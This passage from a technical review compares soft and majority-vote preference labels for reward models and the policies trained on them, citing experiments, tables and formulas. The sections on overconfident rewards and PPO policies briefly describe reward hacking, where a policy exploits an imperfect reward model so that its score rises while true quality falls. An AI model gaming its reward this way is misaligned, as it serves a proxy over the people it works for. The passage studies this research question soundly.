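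| Training data and model size | RewardBench accuracy (soft / majority) | PPE-P accuracy (soft / majority) | PPE-P cross-entropy (soft / majority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1 billion parameters | 44.7% / 58.6% | 55.6% / 56.2% | 0.696 / 0.888 |
| HelpSteer2, 1 billion | 72.2% / 73.5% | 57.3% / 57.4% | 0.679 / 0.678 |
| HelpSteer3, 1 billion | 69.1% / 64.8% | 59.0% / 59.0% | 0.883 / 1.002 |
| PersonalLLM, 1 billion | 71.3% / 68.6% | 57.5% / 58.5% | 0.759 / 1.232 |
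| MultiPref, 8 billion | 72.6% / 69.0% | 60.4% / 59.9% | 0.663 / 0.911 |
| HelpSteer2, 8 billion | 87.1% / 85.1% | 60.4% / 60.0% | 0.732 / 0.669 |

The first row is the best evidence for the dilution view in any of these experiments. A small model trained on about 8,000 pairs from MultiPref did worse than guessing on RewardBench with soft labels, and nearly 14 points better with majority votes. Agreement in MultiPref is especially low, so its soft labels train the model toward small gaps between scores, and a small model might learn little from them. A 3-billion-parameter model also did better with majority votes on this dataset, by 4.2 points. But the 8-billion-parameter model did better with soft labels, which gave higher RewardBench accuracy in four of the table's six comparisons. On PPE-P, the two kinds of label differed by about a point at most in all but one of the six, where the 3-billion-parameter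 model trained on MultiPref did 2.2 points better with soft labels. Fang and colleagues report a single figure for each setting without a range, so it is hard to know how much of the variation on RewardBench is chance.

Soft labels usually gave better cross-entropy. A model that always answered 50% would score 0.693, and most of the majority-vote models did worse than that on PPE-P because they were too confident in their wrong choices. The exception was HelpSteer2, where the two kinds of label tied with the small model and majority votes did better with the large one.

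Fang and colleagues discarded every pair with a tied vote. This makes the comparison fair, since such pairs have no majority, but it removes the pairs whose soft labels differ most from any hard label.

### Graded labels and ties

Liu and colleagues predict a clearer benefit from soft labels, assuming, as before, that annotators' graded answers equal the population's preference on average. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first response. A single yes-or-no vote is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.8 and its variance is 0.16. If annotators can also report a tie, worth 0.5, they could answer 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which keeps the average at 0.8 but reduces the variance to 0.06. On a scale that includes 0.8, every annotator could give that answer, and the variance would be zero.

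All three scales have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data they would produce the same reward model. Liu and colleagues prove that finer scales help when data are limited. They use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise and so limits how far performance can drop from training data to new data. This complexity is never higher with the finer scale. The theorem doesn't specify how much lower it is, and it depends entirely on the assumption about averages.

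To test the theory, they treated a large reward model's scores as the ground truth and generated labels from them. They trained two small language models on 80,000 pairs, minus a held-out set, and ran each condition five times. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Label for each pair | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no vote | 76.7% | 82.4% |
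| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

The gains from grades were 3 to 4 points, well beyond the variation between runs. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source was between 93% and 94% for every kind of label, so the benefit appeared mainly on unfamiliar pairs. The labels had the right average by design, but real annotators' labels may not. The experiment also compared grades with a single random vote rather than the majority of several. The result supports asking each annotator for a finer answer, but it is weak evidence about how a developer should combine four votes.

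Zhang and colleagues saw no such gain in accuracy from keeping all the annotations. Their labels came from people with different tastes, while Liu and colleagues' labels came from one model with one consistent set of scores. The difference in results fits the shared-taste condition, but the two experiments also used different datasets and compared different kinds of labels.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. They computed cross-entropy against the large reward model's probabilities.

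| Share of tied pairs | Llama, RewardBench accuracy | Gemma, RewardBench accuracy | Llama, cross-entropy | Gemma, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% | 1.04 | 6.48 |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A model trained only on ties can minimise its loss by giving every response the same score, so the result in the last row is expected. Replacing three quarters of the clear pairs with ties left accuracy on RewardBench about the same, and replacing only a quarter removed the extreme overconfidence of the models trained on clear pairs alone. Liu and colleagues conclude that a certain share of ties improves learning. This is right for cross-entropy and for accuracy on pairs from the training source, which rose from 93.6% to 95.3% for Gemma when half the pairs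 were ties, but the RewardBench results are too uneven to support it.

### Dropping contested pairs

The experiment with ties is relevant to Meta's practice of discarding pairs with similar responses, but it doesn't show whether the practice is harmful. Liu and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, while a developer who drops ties ends up with fewer pairs. They didn't include a model trained on the same 8,192 clear pairs without the 24,576 ties. If that model did just as well, the ties would have added nothing to accuracy, and a quarter of the clear pairs would have been enough.

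Contested pairs differ from ties because annotators may care a great deal about them. None of the reward-model experiments in this section compared the same model trained with and without its contested pairs. Removing contested items usually hurt the classifiers in Uma and colleagues' survey, partly because hard cases are useful when their labels are right. That reason may not apply when people want different things from a pair, since no label would be right for everyone. Dropping such a pair still has a drawback, because the model then has no evidence that people disagree about it and will score the two responses by what it has learned from other pairs.

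### What pairwise votes cannot reveal

A soft label of 0.5 can mean that everyone finds two responses equally good or that half the population strongly prefers each. A variance should in principle separate these cases, but Fang and colleagues show that pairwise votes alone do not determine it. If opinions of each response follow a bell curve, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P = Φ[(r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)]

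where r is the mean, s is the standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. With means 1 apart and both standard deviations equal to 1, the probability is 76%. With means 2 apart and both standard deviations equal to 2, it is again 76%. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number never changes the votes, so the votes cannot fix the scale.

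Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two absolute judgments of each response, called anchors, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people would put a response above 0 and 50% would put it above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% would put it above 0 and still 50% above 1, the mean is again 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The two thresholds give two equations, which are enough to find the mean and standard deviation.

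The anchors raised accuracy considerably. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored 72.6% on RewardBench with ordinary soft-label training, 78.3% with a variance but no anchors, and 80.7% to 83.1% with anchors. On the other datasets, adding a variance without anchors made little consistent difference.

The anchors probably helped for some reason other than measuring disagreement. Existing datasets have no such judgments, so the researchers took them from Skywork, a reward model, or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges. Skywork alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above any model trained on MultiPref, so the trained models may simply have learned from a better one. Each response's anchors also came from a single score, which doesn't show how much people's opinions of that response vary. A fairer test would give the ordinary soft-label model the same extra labels.

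### Several reward models instead of one

A single score per response can fail to fit people's preferences even when the vote data is perfect. Suppose three equally large groups rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match the soft labels, the preferred response in each pair would have to score 0.69 higher than the other, but the gaps around the loop must add up to zero. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model therefore scores all three equally and predicts 50% for every pair. Majority-vote labels lead to the same result, so the limitation comes from the single score and not from the choice of label.

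Three reward models, one for each group, would match these votes exactly. Halpern and colleagues generalise this idea and call a set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that prefer the first equals the share of people who do. A small set can come close. If a developer could draw k people at random and copy their preferences into k reward models, the average squared error in these shares would be at most 1/(4k), or 0.01 with 25 models. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

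Halpern and colleagues therefore use an approximate method. They train one reward model on the vote shares, then train each new one on the remaining error, adjusting the weights of all the models each time. They tested it on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries, with up to eight models per dataset. Sets of two to four models often had a lower squared error than any single model could achieve by always assigning the whole vote to one response. The models also ranked new responses differently from one another, though less so on the Reddit data.

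The single model in that comparison is a weaker baseline than one trained on soft labels would be. Halpern and colleagues consider only which response each model ranks higher, because they expect the ranking to be the main influence on the chatbot that learns from it. On a pair that splits people 75 to 25, a model that ranks the majority's choice higher is therefore treated as predicting 100%, which gives a squared error of 0.0625. A Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 1.10 predicts 75% and has no error. The paper's result shows that a few reward models can represent disagreement that one ranking cannot, but not whether those models predict vote shares better than one model trained on soft labels.

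## What softer rewards do to the trained policy

Halpern and colleagues expect a reward model's ranking of responses to be its main influence on the chatbot. That depends on how the chatbot uses the scores. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order matters. In reinforcement learning, the sizes of the gaps matter too. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a prompt, and the training algorithm makes those with above-average scores more likely. If the policy had one adjustable logit for each response y, the push on that logit would be

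π(y) × [r(y) − r̄]

where π(y) is the probability of the response, r(y) is its score and r̄ is the policy's average score on the prompt. When all the likely responses have nearly the same score, the push is close to zero, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. A classifier that lowers its probability of "cat" from 0.99 to 0.6 still answers "cat", but a reward model with smaller gaps may slow down the policy's training.

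### Accurate but slow

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this problem through reward variance, which is how much the reward varies across the responses a policy gives to one prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between two responses drawn at random from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

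constant × V^(−1/3)

where V is the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the prompts. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles the minimum time. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's own score. With low variance, the gradient starts small, and the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

A second theorem, for the simplified policy with one logit per response, shows that training can be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly. A reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can still make training fast, because it gives one good response a far higher score than all the others.

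To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward so that it kept every ranking but separated the responses less. They then put all the scores on the same scale and used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, in three runs of six epochs.

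| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, some of the trained reward models even worked better than the true reward. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, and the deliberately compressed one helps make accuracy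 look useless.

High variance is not enough either. When the researchers trained several policies with four public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner, and sometimes fell, when policies were trained with these reward models rather than with the true reward itself.

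Razin and colleagues did not test soft labels, so applying their result to them is an inference. Its first step holds, since Fang and colleagues confirm that soft labels produce smaller reward gaps than majority votes. In the earlier example, where 75% of people prefer the first of two responses, the learned gap was 1.10 with soft labels and 1.69 with the majority votes of panels of four, with ties broken at random. If a policy gives the two responses equal probability, the reward variance is a quarter of the squared gap. It would therefore be 0.30 with soft labels instead of 0.71, and the theorem's minimum time would be about a third longer. The actual slowdown could be larger or smaller, because the theorem gives only a lower limit. Gaps on the training pairs also matter only if they carry over to the responses that the policy is likely to write.

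### What the policy does with a gap

Developers seldom maximise the reward alone. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀, so the objective is the average reward minus β × KL(π‖π₀), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give the solution, which in this notation is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp[r(y) / β]

The best policy therefore multiplies the starting odds between two responses by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the reward gap. If the reward model has learned the soft-label gap exactly, the multiplier is the odds in the vote raised to the power 1/β.

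| Votes | Multiplier at β = 1 | Multiplier at β = 0.5 | Multiplier at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 1 | 3 | 9 | 59,049 |
| 9 to 1 | 9 | 81 | about 3.5 billion |

If the two responses start out equally likely and β is 0.5, the trained policy gives the first 90% of the time after a 3-to-1 vote and almost 99% of the time after a 9-to-1 vote. So with a weak penalty, training on soft labels leads to a policy that nearly always gives the majority's answer, even when the reward model is perfectly calibrated. The smaller reward gap can still affect how long training takes to reach that policy.

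If soft labels halve every reward gap, a developer can halve β and get the same best policy. Rescaling the rewards can also restore the size of the updates, since multiplying every reward by c multiplies the reward variance by c². These two fixes address much of the worry about Zhang and colleagues' reward models, whose confidence fell about as much on agreed pairs as on contested ones. Razin and colleagues' experiment also has limited implications for soft labels, because they had already put the rewards on a common scale.

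Rescaling cannot undo a change that affects only contested pairs. Suppose a developer wants the 3-to-1 pair to have a multiplier of 81 instead of 9. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.25 achieves that, but it also raises the multiplier for the 9-to-1 pair from 81 to 6,561. The contested preference still has half the effect of the clear one on the logarithmic scale. (Some algorithms, including the original version of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, divide rewards by their standard deviation separately for each prompt. This can enlarge the gaps on a contested prompt, along with any noise in them.)

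A developer may want contested preferences to have less influence. If people are evenly divided between a long answer about necklaces and a short one, a reward gap of zero avoids pushing the policy toward either style. But when votes are split because some annotators missed a fabricated fact, the smaller gap is harmful because it weakens the training against fabrication.

### Overconfident rewards

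When a policy trains for too long against an imperfect reward model, the score from the reward model keeps rising while the true reward levels off and then falls, which is called over-optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between the score and the true reward grows predictably with the strength of the optimisation. Overconfidence could make the problem worse, because a reward model that wrongly scores a bad response far above a good one pushes the policy hard towards the bad one.

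Zhu and colleagues show how hard labels can create such a gap. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that single comparison has a 27% chance of favouring the third response. If it does, a reward model that fits the label fully scores the third response infinitely higher than the first, and no fixed KL penalty can prevent the policy from switching to it.

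A soft label made from one vote has the same flaw, so the remedy requires more votes or another source of softness. If five people judged the rare pair, the majority would be wrong about 12% of the time, and a hard label based on the majority would still make the target gap unlimited. A soft label based on all five votes would point the wrong way just as often, but the gap would be unlimited in the wrong direction only if all five were wrong, about 0.14% of the time. After a wrong 3-to-2 vote, the gap would be just 0.41. Zhu and colleagues instead soften the labels with the reward model's own predictions, updating them after each pass through the data. They report better reward models in simulations and with neural networks, but they did not test annotators' votes.

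*InfAlign* (2024) offers less direct evidence. It added a phrase such as "Sure" to the preferred responses in the training data, but to the rejected responses in the test data. Calibrated reward models stayed more accurate than uncalibrated ones. But the paper calibrates rewards by scoring each response by its rank among those the starting policy would write, not by matching the share of people who prefer it.

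### Policies trained from the same human votes

Fang and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether soft labels hurt the policy. They compared two 3-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry reward models, one trained on MultiPref's soft labels and the other on majority votes from the same annotations. They used each to train a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 prompts with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They then used a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, to evaluate each policy's responses to 500 other prompts.

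In best-of-N sampling, with up to 64 responses per prompt, the two reward models performed similarly. Under PPO, the policy trained with the majority-vote model quickly got worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. They do not report the same decline for the soft-label model. The dilution view predicts the opposite, and the majority-vote model was even 4.2 points more accurate on RewardBench. The difference between the two tests makes sense because the size of the gaps between rewards affects PPO but not best-of-N.

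The experiment doesn't show that soft labels are better in general. Fang and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.02 for every reward model and do not report rescaling the rewards. The majority-vote model had larger reward gaps, so the same penalty restrained its policy less, and a stronger penalty might have prevented the decline. Soft labels also didn't guarantee stability. The mean-and-variance model without anchors declined quickly too, although it was apparently trained on soft labels. The comparison covers only one preference dataset and one small policy, excludes evenly split pairs, and uses a reward model rather than people as the final judge.

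Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, trained policies on human votes, in this case upvotes for Reddit comments. They extended DPO, which needs no separate reward model and ordinarily treats the comment with more upvotes as the winner. Their soft label is

(v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

where v₁ and v₂ are the two comments' votes and c controls how strongly the label leans towards one half. With c = 1, votes of 15 to 14 give 0.52 and votes of 101 to 9 give 0.91. Even a unanimous vote gives less than 1, so the gap always has a finite optimum.

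The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the trained policy to the same policy before preference training, after adjusting for length. "Constant smoothing" uses a label of 0.7 for every pair.

| Training labels | Pythia 2.8B, Reddit prompts | Pythia 2.8B, other prompts | LLaMA 7B, Reddit prompts | LLaMA 7B, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 51.8% | 55.9% | 28.0% | 24.2% |
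| Constant smoothing | 50.7% | 49.8% | 38.0% | 45.2% |
| Soft labels from votes | 52.1% | 56.7% | 41.4% | 49.6% |

Training LLaMA on hard labels made it much worse, and soft labels prevented most of the damage. Constant smoothing achieved about three quarters of soft labels' improvement over hard labels on Reddit prompts and over four fifths on the other prompts, so most of the improvement did not require knowing which pairs were contested. With Pythia, soft labels scored less than a point higher than hard labels, and constant smoothing did worse than both. Upvotes are a loose substitute for annotators' votes, because someone who upvotes one comment may never have read the other.

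### Softening a label or giving it less weight

The strongest evidence that soft labels can hurt a policy comes from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), which compares ordinary DPO with two methods that use a soft label p. Conservative DPO puts p directly into the cross-entropy loss. Geometric DPO keeps the preferred response as the winner but multiplies the gap inside the loss by 2p − 1. A label of 0.95 gives a factor of 0.9, a label of 0.55 gives 0.1, and an even split gives 0, so that pair has no effect on training.

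The policy was PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, trained on summaries, conversations and plans for everyday tasks. Two other versions of the planning data, called Skewed and Stairs, contained more moderate labels. The table shows how often a larger model, PaLM 2-L, preferred the policy's response to GPT-4's.

| Dataset | DPO, hard labels | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
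| Reddit summaries | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Helpful conversations | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Harmless conversations | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Plans | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Plans, Skewed | 67.6% | 44.6% | 72.4% |
| Plans, Stairs | 65.9% | 46.2% | 68.9% |

The researchers conclude that soft labels improve alignment, but only their results for the geometric version support that. Conservative DPO, which uses soft labels in the ordinary way, did worse than hard labels on all six datasets and far worse on the plans. With identity preference optimization, a related method that aims for a fixed gap, the ordinary soft version did better than hard labels on some datasets and worse on others.

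Smaller initial updates do not explain why geometric DPO succeeded, because both soft methods start with the same push at the same β. For a label of 0.75 and a policy that treats both responses equally, that push is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a hard label. By the time the policy's implied preference reaches 0.75, the conservative push has fallen to zero, but the geometric push is still 0.18. The geometric push never reaches zero, so the method is closer to giving a majority label less weight than to matching the votes. The researchers also found that geometric DPO worked best on the plans with β = 0.3, compared with 0.1 for ordinary DPO, and the higher β made its updates larger.

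They explain the failure of conservative DPO as a mismatch between predicting preferences and writing text. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, conservative DPO fitted the data accurately, but its most likely action stayed in a low-reward region where the training data were concentrated, so a policy that always picks its most likely output would choose badly. But the simulation set β to 1, and a lower β would have moved that policy towards higher rewards too. On the planning data, conservative DPO predicted preferences best of the three on average, even though it wrote worse plans.

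PaLM 2-L supplied all the labels in these experiments. It was asked which of two responses was better, and the probabilities it gave to "(1)" and "(2)" were averaged over both orders. The hard labels came from the same probabilities. A label of 0.7 therefore measures one model's uncertainty, not a 70–30 split among people. PaLM 2-L also judged the results. The researchers leave human votes to future work.

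Other researchers have weighted human annotations. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each annotator's reliability, infer the preferred response, and give a pair more weight when reliable annotators agree. The weight never falls below one half, so a 3-to-2 vote still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one. *RE-PO* (2025) also weights by reliability and tests this on MultiPref's 227 annotators. The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, rose from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B.

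The gains over ordinary DPO in *RE-PO* suggest that developers can use disagreement without softening the target, but the paper does not compare its method with soft labels from the same votes. Reliability weighting also risks discounting sincere disagreement, as seen in Wright and Augenstein's toxicity task.
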